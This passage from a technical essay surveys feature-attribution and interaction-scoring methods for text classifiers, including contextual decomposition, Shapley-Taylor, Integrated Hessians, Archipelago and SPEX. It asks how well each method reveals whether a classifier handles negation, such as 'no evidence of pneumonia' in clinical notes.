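The proof of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem needs no interactions between measurements. Models A and B each add up one function per measurement, and the scores correctly divide the difference from the baseline. But we cannot infer the model's behaviour at nearby values from that difference. For negation, the theorem therefore limits what we can infer about replacing "no" with other words, while the theorem of You and colleagues limits what we can infer about deleting "no".

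You et al. also call the inputs in a product "correlated", which is misleading because their theorems don't involve data. The minimum error is the same however often "no" and "pneumonia" appear together. Correlation causes a separate problem. When inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once (*The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026).

### What a summary can still do

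Defenders of additive scores can reply that nobody should expect a few numbers to determine a function. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats explanations as statistics of functions, like the mean of a distribution. Two very different sets of incomes can have the same mean, and economists still find means useful. Likewise, a Shapley value of −0.5 for "no" correctly gives the average change in output when "no" is added, whichever classifier produced the output.

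This defence works if the reader only wants to know how a method divides up the difference from a baseline. But few people look at a heat map of a clinical note for that reason. A doctor who sees a blue "no" might conclude that the classifier understood the negation, but that is a claim about the function, which the summary doesn't support.

Some researchers would give up completeness instead. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues then does not apply, because it requires both completeness and linearity, but the theorem of You and colleagues still does, because it covers every possible set of word scores.

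A stronger defence is that when the model is nearly additive, the interactions are small, so the minimum error is also small and the scores predict the effects of deletions well. Interactions are plausibly small between findings in separate sentences, such as a fever and a cloudy patch on the lung that each raise the predicted risk. They are also small in a classifier that only counts negation cues. The defence fails inside a negated phrase whenever the classifier handles the negation properly, because the interaction between the negation and the finding is then as large as the effect of the finding.

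Even the claim that models are nearly additive needs checking for transformers, the networks behind most current language models. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers can't represent additive models, except in trivial cases. A transformer combines words through attention, which takes a weighted average of them. The average of "perfect" and "perfect" is the same as "perfect" alone, whereas an additive model would count the word twice. The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers use. However, trained models that did use it also gave almost constant outputs as "perfect" was repeated, even though their training labels came from an additive rule.

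The theorem rules out exact additivity over all texts, but explaining one text doesn't require that. In tests on film reviews, SHAP was still as good as any method at choosing which words to delete first. It was worse at predicting the outputs after random deletions. On that task, Leemann and colleagues' alternative had up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

Their alternative gives each word two numbers, a value and an importance. The output is the average of the values, weighted by importance. This can imitate a "no" that cancels "pneumonia". If "no" has a value of 0 and 19 times the importance of "pneumonia", it lowers the output from 1 to 0.05. But that "no" would also suppress the pneumonia in "No fever. Pneumonia." An average also can't fall below its lowest value, so two numbers per word can't represent a neutral "not" that turns a positive "good" into a negative "not good".

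Given these theorems, the best way to answer a specific question about negation is often to skip the scores and run the model again on edited text. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this, noting that repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods once users have defined what they want to know. To find out what "no" does in "No evidence of pneumonia", a user can delete it and run the classifier on "Evidence of pneumonia", or replace it and run the classifier on "New evidence of pneumonia". For a note with three negation cues and five findings, 24 runs cover the original note and the removal of each cue, each finding and each cue-finding pair.

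Such tests cover only the questions someone thinks to ask, and the edited text must still make sense. Deleting "no" from "No evidence of pneumonia" leaves a sensible phrase, but deleting "evidence" leaves "No of pneumonia", and the classifier's output for that may reveal little about how it processes real reports.

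## Scores for phrases instead of words

The proof about groups by You and colleagues shows that scoring "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" separately can capture what word scores miss, but it doesn't show how to calculate such scores for a real network. Several teams had already developed methods for scoring whole phrases between 2018 and 2022, and tested them mostly on film reviews, with models that are tiny by today's standards.

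### Splitting the network's state

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which traces the effect of one phrase through an LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory after each word. Its gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control how much old memory it keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on:

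$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the memory after word *t*, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the hidden state that the network passes on, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The forget gate *f<sub>t</sub>*, the input gate *i<sub>t</sub>*, the output gate *o<sub>t</sub>* and the new information *g<sub>t</sub>* all depend on the current word and the previous hidden state. The classifier computes its output from the last hidden state.

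Contextual decomposition splits each hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

β is the part due to the phrase alone, and γ is everything that involves other words. The method splits the memory in the same way. Both parts start at zero, and the method updates them after each word.

Words interact when the network multiplies a gate by something else. If each factor is the sum of a phrase part and an outside part, multiplying them out gives four products. The product of the two phrase parts goes into β, and the three products that involve outside words go into γ. (The network's constant terms need a few extra rules.)

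The gates and the memory also pass through curved functions such as tanh, and the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and colleagues divide the result by averaging over orders, as Shapley values do. If the phrase contributes *y*₁ and everything else contributes *y*₂, the phrase's share of tanh(*y*₁ + *y*₂) is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

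After the last word, the method multiplies β by the weights of the classifier's final layer to get the phrase's score.

The products of "not" and "good" go into γ when the phrase is just "good", because "not" is then outside the phrase, and into β when the phrase is "not good". The score of "not good" can therefore differ from the sum of the scores of "not" and "good".

### The negation experiment

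Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews between 2 and 52 words long. The treebank suits this test because people rated the sentiment of every phrase in each review's grammatical tree, as well as the whole review. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the reviews correctly.

To find negations, they searched for phrases of fewer than ten words that the tree divides into two parts. The first part had to have a negation word in its first two words, and the second had to be positive or negative. Their list of 11 negation words includes "not", "never" and "lacks" but leaves out "no" and "without", two of the most common cues in clinical notes.

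They then calculated the interaction by subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the phrase:

$$\text{interaction} = \text{score}(\textit{isn't a bad film}) - \text{score}(\textit{isn't}) - \text{score}(\textit{a bad film})$$

The interaction scores for negations that produce a positive phrase, such as "isn't a bad film", were clearly separate from the scores for those that produce a negative one, such as "isn't very interesting". Both kinds lay at the outer edges of the range for all short phrases. With leave-one-out occlusion instead, the two kinds overlapped around zero, so many negations appeared to involve no interaction.

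This is good evidence that the LSTM did more than add up the weights of individual words. A model that gave "isn't" a fixed negative weight would have an interaction of zero in both cases.

The method also worked on a reference to time. In a restaurant review containing "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other four methods all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative.

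Murdoch and colleagues also tested longer phrases whose sentiment is the opposite of the whole review's. One review begins by saying that it's easy to love the actress Robin Tunney, "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". They collected phrases like the first half of this review, each between one third and two thirds of the review's length. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. The statistic is 1 for complete separation and 0 if the positive phrases don't tend to score higher.

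| Method | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition (an earlier method for LSTMs) | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. On single words, though, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the weights of a simple linear classifier, almost as high as contextual decomposition's 0.76.

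The 87% doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients made a mistake, because Murdoch and colleagues scored each phrase by adding up its word scores, and an additive method can assign part of the effect of "but" to "love". Still, a reader could easily be wrong to infer from the negative score that the LSTM treated the first half as negative.

### Building a tree

A 20-word sentence contains 210 sequences of one or more consecutive words, far too many to show a reader. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) therefore introduces agglomerative contextual decomposition, which selects some of these phrases and arranges them in a tree. The paper also extends the scoring to other kinds of network.

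Their algorithm starts with single words. It repeatedly takes the highest-ranking groups, adds them to the tree and tries extending each by one adjacent word. It ranks each extension by how much the extra word changes the group's score. In their illustration, "very" and "good" combine into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" makes it negative.

This ranking doesn't isolate interactions, because the change in score includes the new word's own contribution. Even in a model that only adds up word weights, a word with a large weight would rank highly. The negation experiment avoided this by subtracting the scores of both parts.

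The trees can help locate errors. In one review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive, the tree correctly showed "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase about failing to "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The score became wrong only where the two phrases joined, which suggests that the error came from how the LSTM combined them.

Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to use explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. One model was a copy of the other with a quarter of its weights scrambled. For film reviews, the students did better than chance only with the trees or with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between those two was not significant. This is some evidence that phrase scores helped, but little evidence that the tree helped further. The students also ranked the trees highest for trust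 in the model, but that ranking measures plausibility.

### Keeping the context out

Jin and colleagues argued that phrase scores should be non-additive, meaning that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores, and independent of context, so that "pneumonia" gets the same score whatever surrounds it. Without context independence, subtracting the words' scores from the phrase's score doesn't cleanly measure how the words interact, because the score of "pneumonia" may already include some of the effect of "no".

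Contextual decomposition lacks context independence, because its formula for tanh includes *y*₂, the contribution of the words outside the phrase. If the phrase contributes 1 and the other words contribute 0, the phrase's share is tanh(1), or 0.76. If the other words contribute 3 instead, its share falls to 0.38. Context also affects the score through the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues did not split because doing so didn't improve their results. The tree version uses a different rule for nonlinear functions, but how it divides the network's constant terms still depends on the outside words.

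Jin and colleagues proposed Sampling and Occlusion, which needs no access to the network's internals. It scores a phrase *p* in four steps:

1. Remove the words near the phrase and have a language model write replacements that fit the phrase and the rest of the text.
2. Run the classifier on the new text.
3. Replace the phrase with padding, keep the new neighbours and run the classifier again.
4. Subtract the second output from the first, then average the differences over many sets of replacements.

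As a formula:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{S}} \Bigl[s(\text{text with } p \text{ and } \hat{x}) - s(\text{text with padding and } \hat{x})\Bigr]$$

Here *s* is the classifier's output, *x̂* is one set of replacement neighbours and 𝒮 contains all the sets. The experiments used 20 sets and a neighbourhood size of 10 words. Words outside the neighbourhood stay in place, so in a clinical note a heading such as "Family History" could still affect the score.

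The sampling causes a problem for clinical negation. The earlier two-word classifier outputs 1 only for "pneumonia" alone. A language model trained on radiology reports may put "no" before "pneumonia" three quarters of the time, in which case "pneumonia" scores only 0.25. If "pneumonia" follows "no" in a tenth of the samples, "no" scores −0.1. The whole phrase scores 0, so the measured interaction is −0.15 instead of the true −1. The score of "pneumonia" now depends on how radiologists usually write instead of on this particular note. Padding the neighbours would give the correct −1 here, but it did much worse than sampling in the tests by Jin and colleagues.

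The table compares several methods on film reviews, using an LSTM and the 12-layer transformer BERT. It shows how strongly each method's word scores correlated with the weights of a linear classifier, and how strongly its phrase scores correlated with people's sentiment ratings.

| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
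| Phrase fed in alone | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP (additive) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Agglomerative version | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition with sampling | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Sampling helped a lot with BERT and less with the LSTM. GradSHAP, which combines SHAP with Integrated Gradients, beat both older versions of contextual decomposition on phrases, even though it is additive. Most phrases in film reviews contain no negation, so a method can get a good average correlation while handling negation badly. These figures are therefore weaker evidence about negation than the experiment by Murdoch and colleagues.

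In a separate test, people ranked explanations by how much each one made them trust BERT's predictions. They ranked Sampling and Occlusion significantly higher than the agglomerative trees and GradSHAP.

Feeding a phrase to the model by itself is much simpler, and the table shows that it worked well for the LSTM. To show how this method can fail, Jin and colleagues trained another LSTM on the normal reviews plus single words with reversed labels. It classified reviews as accurately as before, but the correlation for single words fed in alone fell to −0.38, while the correlation for Sampling and Occlusion stayed above 0.60. The method could also fail with a clinical model that has only seen full reports, so the model's output for the word "pneumonia" alone may not reflect how it uses the word in a report.

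### What a tree shows about scope

Phrase scores can reveal a faulty link that word scores don't show. For "No fever, denies cough", the earlier classifier with crossed links gets the same word scores as the correct one. Their trees would differ, because a context-independent score for "No fever" is 0 for the correct classifier and 1 for the faulty one.

A tree can also show how much a negation cue covers. Suppose a classifier counts findings, and the tree for "No fever, chills or cough" groups the three findings before adding "No". The group scores 3. If adding "No" lowers the score to 0, the negation covers all three findings. If it lowers the score to 2, the negation covers only one, but the tree doesn't show which. Finding out would require a separate score for "No" with each finding, and this tree has no branches for those pairs.

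For film reviews, Jin and colleagues used the grammatical trees that came with the data. But a classifier can link words that the grammar keeps apart, and a grammatical tree has no branch that groups them. Other methods derive the tree from the model. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction between the resulting parts is weakest.

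That method and the one by Singh and colleagues still allow only unbroken stretches of text. In "Pneumonia, suspected on the earlier film, is now excluded", the shortest stretch that contains both the finding ("pneumonia") and the cue ("excluded") is the whole sentence.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, removed this restriction. Their method can join any two groups of words, wherever they are in the text. It chooses the pair in which removing one group most changes the score of the other. To test explanations of a BERT model, they removed the words that each method ranked as most important. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by an average of 62.8 percentage points with their method, 54.7 with the splitting method and 47.9 with agglomerative contextual decomposition.

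The new method also differs from competing methods in other ways, so a better comparison is with a version of it that could join only neighbouring groups. That version did worse on both datasets, however many words the researchers removed. But letting the method skip words takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs to test grows with the square of the text's length. *PE* (2024) proposes a faster way to build such trees.

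Murdoch and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both tested these methods by comparing phrase scores with human sentiment ratings, which measures plausibility. Human ratings are a reasonable guide to how an accurate model treats most phrases. But if a model wrongly treats "isn't a bad film" as negative, a method that correctly shows this scores worse on the test.

### Phrase scores for large language models

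Contextual decomposition needs access to a network's internal calculations, which companies often don't provide for large language models. Testing many phrases in a long document also takes a lot of computation. Recent tools therefore tend to delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes. They use phrases and sentences mainly to save time and make the results easier to read.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, MExGen, which explains an answer or summary by scoring parts of the source document. MExGen first divides the document into sentences, deletes one or a few at a time and runs the model again. It scores the change by how much less likely the original answer has become or, if the model returns only text, by how different the new answer is. It then divides the most important sentences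 into phrases or words and repeats the process.

The researchers checked the scores by deleting the highest-scoring parts first, up to a fifth of the text, and measuring how much the model's output changed. With Llama 3 8B answering questions about Wikipedia passages, MExGen's best version scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts, scored 38.5. PartitionSHAP was better in one of the eight combinations of model and dataset. MExGen also identified important passages better than the models did when prompted to rank them, though for DeepSeek-V3 the gap was small on one of the two datasets (14.1 against 13.5).

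None of these tests covered negation, and MExGen doesn't reliably keep a cue and its finding together. It gets its phrases from a grammatical analysis of each sentence. Its published rules would probably keep "no evidence of pneumonia" whole in "There is no evidence of pneumonia". But if the report contains only "No evidence of pneumonia", MExGen would probably split the text into "No evidence" and "of pneumonia". When a grammatical phrase has a gap in it, MExGen also splits it into unbroken pieces.

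*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups themselves. Four experts compared explanations that other people had made with CafGa to automatic ones, and found the human-made ones most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. A doctor could use such a tool to keep "no evidence of pneumonia" together. However, groups can't overlap in CafGa or in MExGen's final explanations, so one explanation can't contain scores for both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The older trees do contain overlapping phrases, and comparing those phrases' scores reveals an interaction.

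Some tools calculate phrase or sentence scores from token scores. Token Highlighter averages the scores of a phrase's tokens. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *ICX360*, a toolkit that includes MExGen. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over whole sentences. These averages are easier to read than token scores, but they add no information about interactions between tokens.

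Larger units seem to help people or software predict what a model will do. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three small language models would answer a question about a passage, given their answer to another question about it. They then added an explanation of the earlier answer and measured the change in accuracy. Naming the sentence that MExGen scored highest raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the highest-scoring word changed that share by about one point at most, and sometimes lowered it.

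The models' step-by-step reasoning helped even more, by 18 to 24 points. But one model's reasoning also helped predict the other models' answers, so much of the gain probably came from information about the passage rather than about the model.

Highlighting the whole sentence "No evidence of pneumonia" still wouldn't show whether the model had applied "no" to the finding or ignored it.

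## Scores for pairs and larger sets of words

The phrase methods give "no pneumonia" a single score, so a reader has to subtract the scores of "no" and "pneumonia" to find the effect of combining them. Interaction methods include this subtraction. They give separate scores to each word and each pair of words, and some versions also score sets of three or more.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Suppose a text already contains the words in a set *T*, and we add the words *i* and *j*. The discrete second difference is the part of the resulting change that the two words don't produce separately:

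$$\delta_{ij}f(T) = f(T\cup\{i,j\}) - f(T\cup\{i\}) - f(T\cup\{j\}) + f(T)$$

This difference is zero when adding *i* has the same effect whether or not *j* is there. In a two-word text, *T* is empty, and the size of the difference is the smallest total deletion error that any word scores can have.

In a longer text, the second difference depends on which other words are present, so a method has to average it somehow. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, add the words in a random order, as Shapley values do. For each pair, they take the second difference at the set of words that arrive before both, then average over all orders:

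$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{\delta_{ij}f(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

A single word's score is the change in the output when that word is added to an empty text. All the word and pair scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.

The table applies the index to the four classifiers that read only "no" and "pneumonia".

| Classifier | "No" | "Pneumonia" | The pair |
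| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" cancels the finding | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Adds fixed weights | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "No" reverses the finding | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Subtracts 1 for "no", ignores "pneumonia" | −1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows now differ. Shapley values couldn't separate the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth, because they split the pair's score equally between the two words.

Pair scores can also show that a classifier has linked a negation to the wrong symptom. In "No fever, denies cough", the scores for a correct classifier are −1 for "no" with "fever", −1 for "denies" with "cough" and 0 for every other pair. If the classifier swaps the links, the two scores of −1 move to "no" with "cough" and "denies" with "fever".

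There is some evidence that such scores follow grammar in real language models. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) reports that Shapley-Taylor interactions weaken as the grammatical distance between two words grows, wherever the correlation is statistically significant. The correlation is stronger in models trained to fill in masked words.

### What a missing interaction means

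Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that negation in a sentiment classifier should appear as an interaction between the negation word and the word it modifies. If no such interaction is detectable, they write, "the network needs fixing". They tested a convolutional network, which reads a text through short windows of neighbouring words. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between "won't" and "disappointed" made up 0.778 of the total change in output. They chose this example from a hundred film reviews because it was interesting, so we can't infer from it how often the network handles negation.

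Their claim assumes that the measurement would reveal any interaction in the network, but whether it does depends on what replaces the missing words. The earlier example averaged over reports mentioning pneumonia. There, the classifier that handles negation perfectly output 0.25 when no words were known, 0.25 when only "pneumonia" was known, and 0 whenever "no" was known. The second difference is 0 − 0 − 0.25 + 0.25, or 0, so the measurement shows no interaction even though the network doesn't need fixing.

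The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a classifier only adds word weights on the log-odds scale, and it gives a probability of 10% to the empty text, 90% to "pneumonia", 0.14% to "no" and 10% to "no pneumonia". The interaction between the two words is 0 in log-odds but −0.70 in probabilities, so software that explains probabilities makes the classifier appear to negate.

The exact formula requires the output for every subset of the words, so Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients to choose a few influential words and then looked for interactions among those. This shortcut is risky for negation because Integrated Gradients can give "pneumonia" a score of 0 when "no" reverses the output. The method could then exclude the word before measuring its interaction of −2 with "no".

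Even a real interaction doesn't guarantee that the network handles negation well. A network in which any "no" suppresses every finding has a strong interaction between "no" and "pneumonia" in "no pneumonia", but it will still miss the disease in "No fever. Pneumonia." A better test is whether the interaction between the two words is zero in that second note.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues measure interactions with gradients. Integrated Gradients gives each input a score, and that score is itself a function of all the inputs. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients again, to find how much input *j* contributed to the score of input *i*:

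$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The smooth output for the two-word classifier is again *b*(1 − *a*), where *a* stands for "no" and *b* for "pneumonia". Its mixed second derivative is −1 everywhere, and the integral of αβ is 0.25, so the interaction is −0.25 in each direction. That leaves individual scores of −0.25 for "no" and +0.75 for "pneumonia". The additive classifier gets individual scores of −0.5 and +0.5 and no interaction, so the method distinguishes the two classifiers. But "no" still gets a negative individual score, even though the word alone doesn't change the output.

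Janizek and colleagues motivate Integrated Hessians with exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0 whether they are both on or both off. Integrated Hessians, applied to the smooth version *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, gives different scores in the two cases. When both features are on, each gets +0.5 by itself and the interaction gets −0.5 in each direction. All of these scores are 0 when both features are off. "Not bad" works roughly like this if "not" and "bad" each suggest a negative review but the two together don't.

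They also compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, called it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network called it negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad". Here the missing positive interaction did accompany a wrong answer and suggests where the error arose. This is only one sentence, but DistilBERT was also more accurate overall, at 91% against 82%.

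However, negative words can also interact positively without negation. When a review contains several negative adjectives, they interact positively with each other because each additional one matters less.

Many networks consist of straight pieces joined at sharp bends, and their second derivatives are zero on every piece, so Janizek and colleagues replace the bends with smooth curves before computing interactions. This may not be enough for the network that computes max(0, *b* − 2*a*), where the whole path from the baseline lies on the flat piece. The measured interaction depends on the amount of smoothing and shrinks towards zero as the smoothed network approaches the original. The Shapley-Taylor index uses only the four actual texts and gives −1.

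### Isolating words from their context

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object that the strength of an interaction is not the same as its contribution to the prediction. "Bad" and "awful" may interact positively in a negative review, but presenting the pair as evidence that the reviewer liked the film would confuse readers.

Their method, Archipelago, scores a set of words *I* by keeping those words and replacing all the others with the baseline:

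$$\phi(I) = f(I) - f(\emptyset)$$

To score "very bad" in "not very bad", the method replaces "not" with a neutral token, runs the classifier on the result, and subtracts the classifier's output for a text made entirely of neutral tokens. "Not" therefore has no effect on the score of "very bad". This gives the independence from context that Jin and colleagues wanted, without the sampling they used.

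A separate step identifies which words belong together. For each pair, it calculates the second difference with all the other words present and again with all of them replaced, then squares both results and averages them. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups. The number of model calls grows with the square of the number of words, which is manageable for a sentence.

For "no pneumonia", Archipelago detects the interaction and gives the pair a score of 0, because the model gives the same output for the note and the empty text. It would also detect crossed links in "No fever, denies cough", by grouping "no" with "cough" and "denies" with "fever". But merging words into groups loses detail. In "No fever, chills or cough", "no" interacts with each finding, so all four words form one group with a score of 0, and the reader can't see that the findings don't interact with one another.

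On film reviews with BERT, Archipelago's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's sentiment ratings, compared with 0.79 for Sampling and Occlusion, 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. The comparison used only each method's highest and lowest tenth of scores. People rated whole phrases, whereas Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians produce interaction scores, which leave out what each word contributes by itself. Their low correlations therefore don't show that they are bad at detecting negation.

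### Double negation

Scores for pairs of words are not always enough. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores.

A small model shows why. Let *p* be 1 if the text contains "impress" and 0 otherwise, and let *a* and *b* do the same for "never" and "fails". If each cue reverses the output, then

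$$f = p(1-2a)(1-2b) = p - 2pa - 2pb + 4pab$$

The output is 1 for "impress" alone, −1 when only one of the cues is added, and 1 for all three words. Shapley values divide each term equally among its words, so "impress" gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 4/3, or 1/3. Each cue gets −1 + 4/3, which is also 1/3. Both cues therefore appear to support the praise, although either one alone would turn it into criticism.

| Words | Shapley value | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | Shapley-Taylor, up to triples |
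| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "impress" | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| "never" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| "fails" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" and "impress" | – | −2/3 | −2 |
| "fails" and "impress" | – | −2/3 | −2 |
| "never" and "fails" | – | 4/3 | 0 |
| All three | – | – | 4 |

The pair scores correctly show that each cue works against "impress". But they also give 4/3 to the pair "never" and "fails", although these words have no effect on this output without "impress". The 4/3 is a third of the three-word effect, which the index divides equally among the three pairs when it is limited to pairs. Only the three-word score of +4 shows that the second cue undoes the first.

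The problem of the additive twin also arises with pair scores. A classifier that computes *p* − (2/3)*pa* − (2/3)*pb* + (4/3)*ab* has exactly the same word and pair scores as the original. Its output for "never" with "impress" is +1/3, so it would classify a plain negation as mild praise.

The sign of the cue pair's score also doesn't show whether the second negation cancels the first or repeats it. A patient who says "I don't have no pain" probably means that there is no pain, so the second negation only repeats the first. If a classifier outputs 1 for "pain" and −1 when either or both negations accompany it, the two negations still get a positive pair score of +2/3.

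An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, does worse on the double negative. The second difference for "never" and "impress" is −2 without "fails" and +2 with it. The index averages these two values, so the pair scores 0, as does "fails" with "impress". A reader would conclude from these scores that neither cue affects the word it negates.

### Finding the few sets that matter

There are too many pairs and larger sets of words for scoring them all to be a practical remedy. The median discharge summary in the coding study by Douglas and colleagues has 1,627 words, which form 1.3 million pairs and more than 700 million triples.

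SPEX avoids listing them by assuming that only a few sets matter. It writes the classifier's output on a masked text as a sum over sets of words:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq N} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

*S* is the set of words that remain, and each term's sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the words in *T* remain. The coefficients *F*(*T*) are a kind of Fourier transform, and most of them should be close to zero.

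To find the large coefficients, SPEX chooses masks that sort the coefficients into groups whose sums it can calculate. It then shifts the masks, which flips the signs of the coefficients in a pattern that depends on the words in each set. If one coefficient dominates its group, the pattern of signs identifies its words. Because the smaller coefficients add noise, SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, like those used to repair garbled digital messages. It subtracts each coefficient it finds and repeats the process.

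Kang and colleagues tested how well several explanations predicted DistilBERT's output on randomly masked film reviews. The table gives the share of variance each one explained. A negative number means the explanation did worse than always guessing the average.

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
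| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |

SHAP's numbers are very poor partly because its scores must sum to the output for the full text but don't have to predict the output for masked texts. The fairer comparison, with LIME, shows that interactions account for a good part of the classifier's behavior. SPEX's lead was larger on some questions about short passages. When Llama 3.2 3B answered questions involving counting or arithmetic about passages of 32 to 63 words, SPEX explained 58% of the variance and LIME explained 29%.

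SPEX needs about 43,000 model calls for the longest reviews. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many for explanations of the same accuracy. It uses the fact that important interactions tend to be hierarchical, meaning that when a set of three words matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. For the sets with the largest coefficients in the paper's tests, more than 80% of the subsets one word smaller also had coefficients among the largest. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on random masks, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate it, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

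An exact double negative doesn't have this hierarchy. In the "never fails to impress" model, only two coefficients differ from zero, one for the pair of cues and one for all three words. A decision tree grows by choosing the word that best separates high outputs from low ones, but here the average output is 0 with or without any given word, so the tree has no basis for choosing the first one. A real classifier probably responds a little to "fails" by itself, which would help the tree choose. Still, Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees did poorly when the interactions were few but not hierarchical.

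Other research supports the idea that few interactions matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number at 50 to 150 per input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs on all the masked versions of an input. Extracting every interaction still takes exponentially many calls, so Zhang and colleagues treat only a sample of the prompt's words as inputs.

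*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists two conditions under which theory predicts that few interactions matter. The network must not rely on interactions among very many words, and its output must respond monotonically to masking. Denied findings fit the second condition badly. For the classifier in which "no" cancels "pneumonia", the average output rises from 0 with neither word to 0.5 with one, then falls back to 0 with both. There can still be few interactions, as there are here, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

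For a doctor, the bigger worry is that a short list may leave out an important phrase. SPEX explained the longest reviews with an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words. It keeps the sets of words that most affect the model's output across random masks, which remove about half the words on average. A single "no evidence of pneumonia" in a long discharge summary could easily fall below the cutoff, even if it decides the answer to the doctor's question. It would then be better to measure the pair "no" and "pneumonia" directly, which takes four model calls with the rest of the text held fixed.

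### Which word acts on which

A pair score of −1 for "no" and "pneumonia" is the same whichever word comes first, so it doesn't show which word negates the other.

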